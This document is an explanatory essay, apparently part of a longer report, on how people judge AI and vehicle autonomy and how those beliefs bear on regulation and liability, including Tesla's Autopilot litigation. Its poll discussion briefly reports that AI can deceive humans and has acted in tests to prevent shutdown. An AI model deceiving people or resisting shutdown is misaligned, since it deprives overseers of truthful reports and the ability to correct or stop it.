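
AI systems also do scientific work. Anthropic asked two of its Claude models to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. *Claude accelerates protein design* says that in one version of the test the models had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of processing time on specialised chips. Protein engineers have historically needed months for each target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design software, screened the candidates and beat human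 experts on some targets.

People still chose the targets, wrote a long prompt and supplied the tools. Someone who says that AI "can only do what humans tell them to do" would be right about this project's goal but wrong about most of its steps.

No poll seems to have asked the public whether AI can do a day's work unaided, so it is unknown how many people underestimate AI agents. The closest is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The poll asked 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 whether AI could already do various things, would be able to later, or never would. Of the respondents, 24% got at least 12 of the 16 scored answers right, and 15% got seven or fewer.

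Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly. They were least likely to recognise the abilities most at odds with the idea that AI only follows orders. Just under half knew that it could deceive humans, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent people from shutting it down. But researchers had mostly seen AI resist shutdown in tests, so a person thinking of everyday chatbots had some reason to answer "not yet". The quiz also included things that AI could not do, such as feel genuine emotions, so anyone who said that AI could do everything would have got some answers wrong.

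Some people may underestimate AI because they think certain jobs require feelings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience, such as the ability to feel pleasure and pain, to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task in the survey for which most researchers thought this. The median member of the public put the chance that AI already had subjective experience at 5%. Anyone who held both views would conclude that AI almost certainly could not do these jobs yet, whatever it had produced.

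Other polls measure what people would allow AI to do, which doesn't show how capable they think it is. YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI agent shop for them at all, and in another poll, 65% said they definitely would not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on without human oversight. A person can refuse because they think the machine is incapable, or because they think it is capable and do not want it spending their money. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether people underestimate AI, since a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. But that result concerns the speed of progress, and AI can improve quickly while people still direct every step.

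### A disputed discovery

Specialists sometimes disagree about how much an AI system did by itself. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that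 it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Anthropic responded to the suspicion that the Copenhagen work had leaked, but its reply did not address how much its staff told the agents. The similarity between the findings does not settle that question either, because two groups searching similar databases for the same kind of pattern may well find the same thing, whether people or agents do the searching. Both sides also have something at stake, since Anthropic sells Claude and the Copenhagen team could lose credit for being first.

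Staff can hardly have directed every step, because all 950 agents running the whole time would have done almost 20,000 hours of work in less than a day. But people could have chosen the databases, described the pattern to look for and decided which results were worth pursuing. If they told the agents to look for relatives of CRISPR in a particular group of viruses, much of the insight was human. The company's account is much stronger if they asked only for something new and interesting. The instructions Anthropic gave the agents would be better evidence of their autonomy than the number of agents or the likeness to the Copenhagen work.

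## Whether believing AI is autonomous raises support for regulation

Experiments suggest that beliefs about how autonomous AI is have little or no effect on how much regulation people want. An effect would be plausible, since someone who thinks AI systems already run without people might call for a ban, while someone who thinks a clerk approves every decision might see no need for rules. It is less clear whether these beliefs change which rules people want.

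A survey can easily miss the difference between how much regulation people want and what they want it to govern. The amount can range from leaving a technology alone to banning it, and the rules might cover the manufacturer, the user, the advertising or the need for a human supervisor. Suppose one voter thinks Level 2 cars drive themselves and wants the government to test the software before anyone can buy it. Another knows that the driver must watch the road and wants cameras to check that they do. Both might answer 6 out of 7 when a pollster asks whether the technology needs regulation, and the pollster would conclude that the first voter's mistake made no difference.

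### An assistant that turns itself on

The most direct test comes from Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults recruited through Prolific, an online platform. Three experiments, with 2,446 people, varied how autonomous an AI seemed, while Experiment 2 varied only whether it could feel.

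In Experiment 1, 254 people read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks things up. About half read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently. In one example, a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, and Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. The others read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. Everyone then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake at work and made it work overtime while its colleagues could stop.

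People who read that Corion depended on others rated its autonomy at 12 out of 100 on average, while those who read that it acted alone rated it at 75. The second group also saw AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But they were not significantly more in favour of bans on advanced AI. Their average support was about 0.2 points higher, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three (*p* = .335).

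In Experiments 3 and 4, 741 and 1,451 participants read that Corion was autonomous, able to feel, both or neither. Experiment 3 labelled the two qualities, but Pauketat and colleagues dropped the labels in Experiment 4 in case they had clashed with people's own ideas of what the words meant. In both experiments, people who read that Corion was autonomous saw AI as more harmful, but their support for bans did not differ significantly (*p* = .401 and .936).

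This looks odd at first, because if the description made AI seem more harmful, it should apparently have raised support for bans too. In the four experiments, people who saw AI as harmful were much more likely to support bans, with correlations between .45 and .58, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link.

But the expected rise is very small. The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and an effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The expected effect on support for bans is the effect on perceived harm multiplied by the correlation, which assumes that only perceived harm explains the link. The effects for Experiments 3 and 4 are calculated from the published test statistics.

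| | People | Effect on perceived harm | Correlation between harm and support for bans | Expected effect on support for bans | Size of the difference found, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 254 | 0.28 | .51 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Experiment 3 | 741 | 0.24 | .45 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Experiment 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | .58 | 0.06 | Less than 0.01 |

The experiments were too small to reliably detect effects this small. Each had at best about a one-in-three chance of doing so, and all three would miss the expected effects about half the time even if those effects were real. The results therefore do not prove that believing an AI is autonomous has no effect on support for bans.

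Together, the three experiments show that any effect of perceived autonomy on support for regulation is small. It is unlikely to be much above a tenth of a standard deviation, or about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, even though Pauketat and colleagues moved perceived autonomy by 63 points out of 100. Mistaking a Level 2 car for a Level 3 one is presumably a much smaller shift in belief. The result also applies to underestimating autonomy, since people who read that Corion could do nothing alone were not noticeably less supportive of bans.

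People who read that Corion was autonomous also agreed more that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. In Experiment 1 this effect (0.44 for one measure and 0.33 for the other) was larger than the effect on perceived harm. These attitudes may have lowered support for regulation, because someone who has just felt sorry for an unfairly treated assistant may be a little less willing to ban its successors.

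The questions about bans were also a poor match for Corion. One was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and another about a ban on developing sentience in AI. Neither concerns an office assistant that turns itself on. A participant might have concluded that such assistants should have an off switch or a human supervisor, but the scale had no question that would have recorded that view.

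Descriptions of feelings did affect scores on the scale, but inconsistently. Reading that Corion could feel raised support for bans in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the arrival of ChatGPT between Experiments 2 and 3, or the explicit labels, might have changed the reaction. Neither explanation is well established, and the reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on any single result from this scale.

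### Robots that ignore orders

Unlike Pauketat and colleagues, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) found an effect in an older experiment, *Can we control it?* They showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those told that the robots were autonomous considered robots in general a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

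Złotowski and colleagues concluded from a statistical analysis that both kinds of threat contributed to the opposition, and that the threat to jobs, resources and safety often had the stronger effect. This part of their evidence is weaker because they randomly assigned people to videos but could not randomly assign how threatened they felt. People who were already hostile to robotics might have reported both more threat and more opposition.

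The results may differ partly because "autonomous" meant different things in the studies. Corion changed its own goal, but only from arithmetic to reading about the weather. A robot that can disregard orders sounds like it might refuse to stop, so Złotowski and colleagues may have measured a reaction to disobedience. Disobedience is not what people get wrong about most products. For example, a driver who overestimates a Level 2 car expects it to watch the road for them but still obey the brake pedal.

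The studies also differ in how closely their questions matched what participants had seen or read. People who had just watched robots and been alarmed by them said whether they supported robotics research. Participants in the Corion experiments read about an assistant and then gave their views on enhanced humans. It is also easier to object to more research than to support a global ban, so the same unease might show up in one measure and not in the other.

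Video may be more vivid than a list of facts about an invented product. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper by the same group, used four-minute documentary-style films with real footage of robots cleaning, driving and looking after the elderly. The 311 participants answered questions about threats to jobs and safety before they said whether they supported robotics research. If the 2017 experiment used the same order, those questions may have put people in a worried frame of mind. Pauketat and colleagues asked about harm and bans in random order.

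The 2016 experiment also shows that a robot's appearance and abilities, not only its autonomy, can turn people against robotics research. Yogeeswaran and colleagues varied whether the robot looked human or mechanical, and whether viewers heard that it could outperform humans at activities such as tennis and chess. When told that the robot could outperform humans, people supported research less if it looked human than if it looked mechanical. When the film did not compare robots with people, this difference disappeared, with a slight tendency in the opposite direction. People who oppose robotics research after such a film may be objecting more to competition from robots than to their autonomy.

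The two sets of experiments are compatible if a frightening portrayal of robots raises opposition to robots, while a mild portrayal of one assistant hardly affects views about banning other technologies. But neither group of researchers asked whether a person should have to supervise the machine. Beliefs about autonomy are most directly connected with that rule, and they could raise or lower support for it. Someone who thinks AI already works alone might want a supervisor restored, or might think a supervisor would have nothing to do.

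None of the participants held a mistaken belief about Corion either, because an invented product is exactly as autonomous as it is described to be. These experiments test whether believing AI is autonomous affects support for regulation. A real misconception can distort policy only if people also want something different from what they would want if they knew the facts.

### Support among people who know more

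Surveys mostly find that people who know more about AI are more supportive of regulating it, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were driving the demand. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28 out of 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk and among people who knew more about it, after controlling for age, education, income and several other differences.

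In the quiz behind the second finding, people counted as knowledgeable if they identified face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence. About 23% got all three right. None of the questions concerned what AI does by itself, so a person could pass and still believe that chatbots look up their answers in a database.

Careless answers may also explain some of the link. Someone who clicks at random will usually fail the quiz and will average about 4 on the regulation question, well below 5.28. That alone would make low scorers look less supportive. This is a real possibility, since around 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. But the effect would have to be large to hide a substantial tendency for low scorers to be more supportive.

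Experience with AI makes only a modest difference to how much regulation people want. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 American adults surveyed in June and July 2026 said there was too little regulation of AI, including 71% of people who did not use AI and 63% of heavy users. Using AI does not necessarily mean understanding it, since regular users in the Searchlight Institute's poll were no better than others at saying how a chatbot works. But if unfamiliarity were the main reason people support regulation, heavy users should have been far less likely to support it.

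The public can also want strict rules while knowing only some of the facts. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults. The average score on its knowledge quiz was 48%, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted strict regulation. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans, college admission or parole.

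That last result concerns supervision directly, and it does not depend much on what people believe about current systems. A person can object to unsupervised parole decisions whether they think these happen every day or never. A mistaken belief would have more effect on how urgent the issue seems to them. If they thought a judge already reviewed each decision, they might approve of a rule requiring review but see no reason to campaign for one.

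Such surveys cannot show exactly what people had in mind when they answered. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that many people do not count familiar products such as Google Translate as AI, so a person who wants AI regulated may not want any rules for the AI they use most. Asking how much regulation people want does not reveal this misunderstanding of what the rules would cover.

### Fear of losing control

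In a German survey, the link between fear of uncontrollable AI and views on regulation depended heavily on which question people were asked about regulation. Interviewers telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over in June 2023 on behalf of the federal government. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend directly on which others. In their model, 90% of people thought there should be legal requirements for AI. They estimated that the fear of AI becoming uncontrollable accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in this answer, but 87.7% of the variation in whether people thought the EU's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

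The second percentage seems to describe variation in the model's predictions, not differences between individual people, so it does not show that fear almost determines people's views of the EU rules. In the paper's tables, 48% of people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed and 14% of those who somewhat disagreed. By a rough calculation from those figures, fear accounts for about 9% of the variance in whether a person called the rules too weak. That is a clear link for a survey of this kind, but it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

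The same tables imply that about 91% of the most fearful people and 88% of the least fearful supported having at least some legal requirements. With support this high in both groups, a yes-or-no question can reveal little about how beliefs affect it. The difference appeared only when people judged how strict the rules should be.

People who feared losing control wanted stricter laws. This counts against the idea that beliefs about AI affect only which rules people choose, since strictness is partly a matter of how much regulation they want. However, the fear may not cause the preference. Distrust of technology companies might lead to both, and Cremaschi and colleagues could not separate these possibilities with a single survey. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU rules, so most were judging a law that was new to them.

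Fearing that AI will become uncontrollable is also different from believing that today's systems are autonomous. A person who correctly understands that a chatbot only answers when somebody types may still worry about future systems.

### Which rules people choose

When surveys offer a choice of policies, the amount of regulation people prefer often varies separately from its target. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each person nine pairs of invented proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one added to a proposal's appeal.

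Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals aimed at safety than proposals aimed at innovation. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. The overall level of support can be misleading. For example, respondents in China agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but their preference for safety over innovation was weak and not statistically significant (*p* = .072). They preferred rules written by governments and rules made at the national level. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred rules written by technology firms.

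People who passed the knowledge quiz preferred safety over innovation about as much as everyone else, but they favoured government over company rules more strongly. This fits the idea that knowledge changes the target of regulation, but it does not settle the matter. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the comparison and made it alongside several others, and knowledgeable people may also differ in other ways. In a separate comparison, people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs also favoured government rules more strongly than people with none of these, but they cared less about safety.

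Perceived unpredictability may reflect beliefs about autonomy better than the quiz does, because a machine that acts on its own is harder to predict than one that only follows instructions. People who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. But the question was about AI's consequences for society, which people can find hard to foresee even if every machine only follows instructions.

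*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of cause because it includes an experiment. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Respondents knew little about the technology. Only 24% correctly answered that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction, rather than by following predefined rules or copying how the human brain works. Random guessing would have produced 33%. Only 12% came close when estimating the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, and most guessed too high. Even so, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

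Battiston and colleagues then randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. These were their effects, compared with reading nothing:

| | Wants politicians to intervene | Supports tax credits for innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic statement | 2.6 points lower | 3.3 points higher |
| Balanced statement | 4.0 points higher | 3.6 points higher |
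| Pessimistic statement | 6.7 points higher | No clear effect reported |

People who read the pessimistic statement were also more supportive of taxing robots than those who read the optimistic one, so the statements did change which policies people wanted. But they changed the share who wanted any intervention by at least as much, which would be unexpected if messages about technology mainly affected which policies people want. All three statements slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, even the one that praised the technology.

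The statements were about jobs and wages, not how much machines do on their own, and each ended by promising particular policies. A reader could have come to support those policies without changing any belief about AI. Participants also had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue, which must have kept its message fresh in their minds.

When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's effect if it had persisted in full, though it could have missed the smaller effects. One speech therefore seems unlikely to change policy through public opinion. Repeated exposure might work differently, for example on a car owner who sees the name "Autopilot" every day.

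Willingness to act was much weaker than stated support. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only around 3% went on to sign one on Change.org. Part of the drop occurred because participants had to wait until the end of the survey for the link. Still, politicians hear mostly from the few who act, and those few could hold different beliefs from the rest.

Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to the question of autonomy, in which Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of an AI system doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected workers' views on restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not on traditional redistribution. Beliefs about what a machine can do may therefore influence some policy preferences but not others. Because the videos gave people true information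 about AI, the experiment shows how learning about a capability affects preferences, not how a misconception does.

Support for a ban is a particularly poor measure of support for regulation. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,000 people, who could choose any number of policies. About 40% wanted policymakers to tax AI companies and data centres and share the money with the public, 37% wanted free retraining for workers, only 18% wanted to ban the use of AI, and 9% wanted policymakers to do nothing. Pauketat and colleagues measured support only for bans, so their experiments could not have shown whether believing AI is autonomous made people want more modest rules.

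The Verasight list did not include a rule about human supervision. Its options mostly concerned jobs and money, so someone worried about a machine making decisions alone would have had to choose between a ban and policies about something else. Even a survey that offers a choice of regulatory targets can therefore omit the one relevant to beliefs about autonomy.

It is therefore plausible but unproven that misconceptions change which rules people want more than how much regulation they want. Support for bans hardly moved in the Corion experiments, which supports the claim that the amount changes little. The experiments provide no evidence on whether misconceptions change which rules people want. The findings on knowledge fit the overall idea, but the German survey and the effects of the political statements suggest that beliefs and messages can also affect how much regulation people want.

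### A study that could separate amount from target

A better test would use a real product that people misjudge. Researchers could ask several thousand adults who has to watch the road in a particular Level 2 car, then show a random half a short, accurate explanation and the other half an unrelated video of the same length. Correcting real mistakes would be more informative than inventing a product, and it would avoid the ethical problem of giving people false beliefs about a car they might drive.

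All participants would then answer a general question about how much regulation such cars need, and choose between pairs of detailed proposals, as in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. The proposals could vary in whether they require the car to monitor the driver's attention, restrict what the company may call the system, make the company prove its software safe before selling it, or ban the system from some roads. They could also vary in how heavy the penalties are, so that the effect of a proposal's strictness can be separated from the effect of what it targets.

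The study should include a system whose autonomy people underestimate, such as a robotaxi. Someone who thinks remote staff steer every car might want a rule about the staff's driving licences, while someone who knows the staff only answer the cars' questions might prefer a rule that makes companies publish how often the cars ask for help. Correcting both overestimates and underestimates would show whether the two mistakes push people's preferences in opposite directions.

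An experiment testing whether correcting this belief changes support for regulation would have to be larger than most so far. An 80% chance of detecting a change of a tenth of a standard deviation requires about 3,100 people in two equal groups, all of whom must hold the mistaken belief for a correction to change their minds. If 42% of people do, the share of vehicle owners who chose a definition J.D. Power counted as wrong in 2026, researchers would need to recruit about 7,500. They should also ask the same people again a few months later, because the effects of the political statements faded quickly.

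If the idea is right, people who received the correction would choose different rules from mistaken people who did not, but the two groups' views on the amount of regulation would differ by no more than a small margin fixed in advance. A statistically insignificant difference would not be enough, because a small study can also find that when there is a real effect. If the corrected group wanted noticeably more or less regulation overall, the idea would be wrong. If they still wanted the same rules as before, the misconception would not have distorted their preferences, even though they had been mistaken about the car.

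## How misjudged automation affects liability and the reach of rules

Voters' beliefs about autonomy seem to have little effect on how much regulation they want, but other people also shape rules. Customers complain to regulators, jurors decide who pays after a crash, and legislators have their own beliefs about autonomy. A misconception could matter a great deal through one of these routes even if it hardly changes voters' support for regulation.

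### Complaints and officials

Complaints can work quickly, as they did against Mercedes-Benz's 2016 E-Class advertisement. The people who complained evidently knew that the car could not drive itself, so the company was responding to the worry that others would be misled.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, used the same reasoning when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. It concluded that the name might lead drivers to think the system could do more than it could, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in a lawsuit against Tesla. Tesla recalled cars with Autopilot in December 2023. But NHTSA also had crash reports in which drivers had braked or steered late or not at all, and it thought Autopilot did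 too little to keep drivers attentive. It would probably have acted on that evidence whatever the system was called.

Legislators' beliefs are harder to trace. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Of these officials, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

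People who feel uninformed are not necessarily wrong. In J.D. Power's quizzes, owners who claimed more knowledge did no better than the rest, and officials who feel ignorant may be more likely to call an expert. Of the officials, 57% also thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

The survey gives mixed evidence on whether officials' beliefs drive their policies. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who wanted AI regulated rose from 56% to 74%. The two shifts may be connected, but ChatGPT came out between the surveys and could have affected both. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most risks and benefits, yet 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted regulation in 2023, so party seems to have mattered more than beliefs about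 what AI would do.

These beliefs were about AI's consequences, not about how much it does by itself, so it is an inference that officials' misconceptions about autonomy have distorted AI law. The inference is reasonable, since officials read the same advertisements and headlines as everybody else, but testing it would take a survey of legislators like the ones of car owners.

### Blaming an "autonomous robot"

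Jurors' beliefs about a device can affect the damages they award, so it matters whether people blame a device more when they think it acts alone. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, gave 145 people short accounts of accidents. In one, a metal rod that a device was moving along the production line impaled a factory worker in the shoulder. Some participants read that the device was an "autonomous fabrication robot" and others that it was a "fabrication machine", but the text was otherwise the same.

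Participants blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines on a seven-point scale. They also credited the robots with slightly more agency, meaning abilities such as self-control, and this appeared to explain part of the extra blame. In a second experiment, with 143 people, the difference in blame was 0.35 points.

However, the label did not shift blame away from people. In the first experiment, participants also rated the manager responsible for the workers' safety, and the manager's blame differed by 0.03 points between the two versions, with an uncertainty range from 0.08 points less blame to 0.15 points more. At most, then, calling the device autonomous reduced the manager's blame by a little over a quarter of the amount it added to the device's.

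A third experiment had the same result. Dawtry and Callan told 282 people about an armed military robot that fired during a raid, after which a girl died of her wounds. When they described the robot as more sophisticated, its average blame rating rose from 2.95 to 3.53. The commanding officer's rating stayed at about 5, and the operator's fell from 4.90 to 4.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People blamed the humans much more than the robot in both versions.

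Automation may affect blame differently in cars than in factories. Dawtry and Callan cite earlier studies in which people blamed the driver less, and the manufacturer more, when the car was autonomous. A factory manager has to keep workers safe whether the device is a robot or a loom, but a car that really drives itself takes over the driver's job. A juror who mistook a Level 2 car for a self-driving one might therefore excuse a driver who should have been watching the road. No experiment discussed here tested that mistake, so this too is an inference.

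Dawtry and Callan's participants could also blame the robot more without blaming anyone else less, but when a jury divides fault, the shares must total 100%, so adding to one party's share means reducing another's. Even if a juror is angry with the robot, only its maker or owner can pay damages.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator and sped up from 45 mph, the most Autopilot allowed on that road, to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

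McGee was right about Autopilot's level of automation. He testified that it did not make the car self-driving and that he had to react to stop signs himself. But he also thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and he expected it to stop for a parked car. Most of Singer and Jenness's AutonoDrive drivers had the same combination of beliefs. McGee testified after the crash, so his account is not fully reliable evidence of what he believed while driving.

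The car locked the driver out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot.

#### How the marketing came in

Before McGee bought the car, Tesla had released a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk. He said his ideas came from information on the car and probably from online videos, one of which showed people driving without using their hands.

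Judge Beth Bloom dismissed one of the claims, negligent misrepresentation, because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and neither Benavides Leon nor Angulo had.

Tesla's marketing still counted towards another claim, that the company had failed to warn drivers properly. A manufacturer does not have to warn of an obvious danger, and a court judges obviousness by what a reasonable person would see, whatever the particular driver knew. Tesla argued that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom asked instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She ruled that a jury could reasonably conclude this was not obvious, given what Tesla had said about the system over the years.

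An advertisement can therefore help make a company liable for a crash even if the driver never saw it, because it affects what the average person would think. This is the best-documented way that public misconception leads to legal consequences. But Bloom was deciding only whether the claim could go to a jury, and the evidence that the public was confused was thin. She cited a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims' side, conceded that she had no study showing that the name confused users. Teoh's telephone survey, in which people trusted "Autopilot" more than four other names, came closer, though it covered drivers in general and not owners.

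Public belief can also help decide whether a product is defective. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defence side, explains that plaintiffs in Florida can use either of two tests. One asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other weighs its risks against its benefits, regardless of what people believe about it. Under the first test, two identical cars could receive different verdicts if one had been sold with grander claims, and a company whose product people underestimate would face a lower standard.

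The main complaints about Autopilot's design also did not depend on the public misunderstanding it. The victims' side argued that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it was not meant for, that the system monitored their attention poorly, and that it should have braked or warned McGee. The owner's manual limited Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could activate it on the two-lane rural road where he crashed.

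#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

This outcome is not typical, since many similar cases had been dismissed or settled. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, and that *Benavides* was the first in which the victim was a third party. Jurors may simply have more sympathy for a bystander than for a drunk driver. The *Benavides* verdict also does not show what the jurors believed about Autopilot.

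Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash and that the victims' lawyers had misled the jury with Musk's predictions about future cars. If so, the jurors wrongly held a 2019 car to the standard of cars that did not yet exist. But Bloom had also cited Musk's claims about the present, including that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers.

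McGee's foot on the accelerator favours Tesla, since drivers cannot expect a car to brake while they are pressing that pedal. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators reached a similar conclusion about another Tesla, which hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. That driver had pressed the pedal all the way down, whereas McGee had pressed it no more than 20%, and both sides in the McGee case agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree.

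The two sides also disagreed about cause. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Bloom answered that an injury can have several causes, and that a better design would probably have kept McGee more attentive. Tesla replied that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. Tesla's argument would be stronger if Level 2 systems had a clear safety benefit of their own, but Cicchino's study of crash reports did not find one.

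In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the appeals court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the law should not oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. The case was still pending in August 2026.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned, or at least the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, which would leave about $128 million, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The article also reports that a Florida state senator's bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driver assistance stalled in committee in March 2026. One of Tesla's lobbying firms in Florida has recently worked on this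 issue. A legislature may thus change liability rules because a company wants it to, whatever the public believes about its cars.

People who sue over the advertising itself have a harder time. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court stopped buyers from suing as a group over claims that Tesla's cars could fully drive themselves. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. In Florida, by contrast, the victims could use Tesla's public statements without showing that the driver had come across any of them. The claims and the law differ, but the result is odd because Tesla aimed its advertising at the buyers.

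### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall too heavily on the human operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over what it did, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

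One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Pilot error alone doesn't explain the crash, because automation had taken away the practice the pilots needed and then disconnected when flying by hand was especially difficult.

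Overestimating and underestimating automation should push blame in opposite directions. People who think the machine was doing everything may excuse a negligent supervisor, while people who think the supervisor was in full control may blame someone who had seconds to understand a failure. Elish's case studies document the second pattern in particular accidents, but the claim that people generally blame operators too much is an inference.

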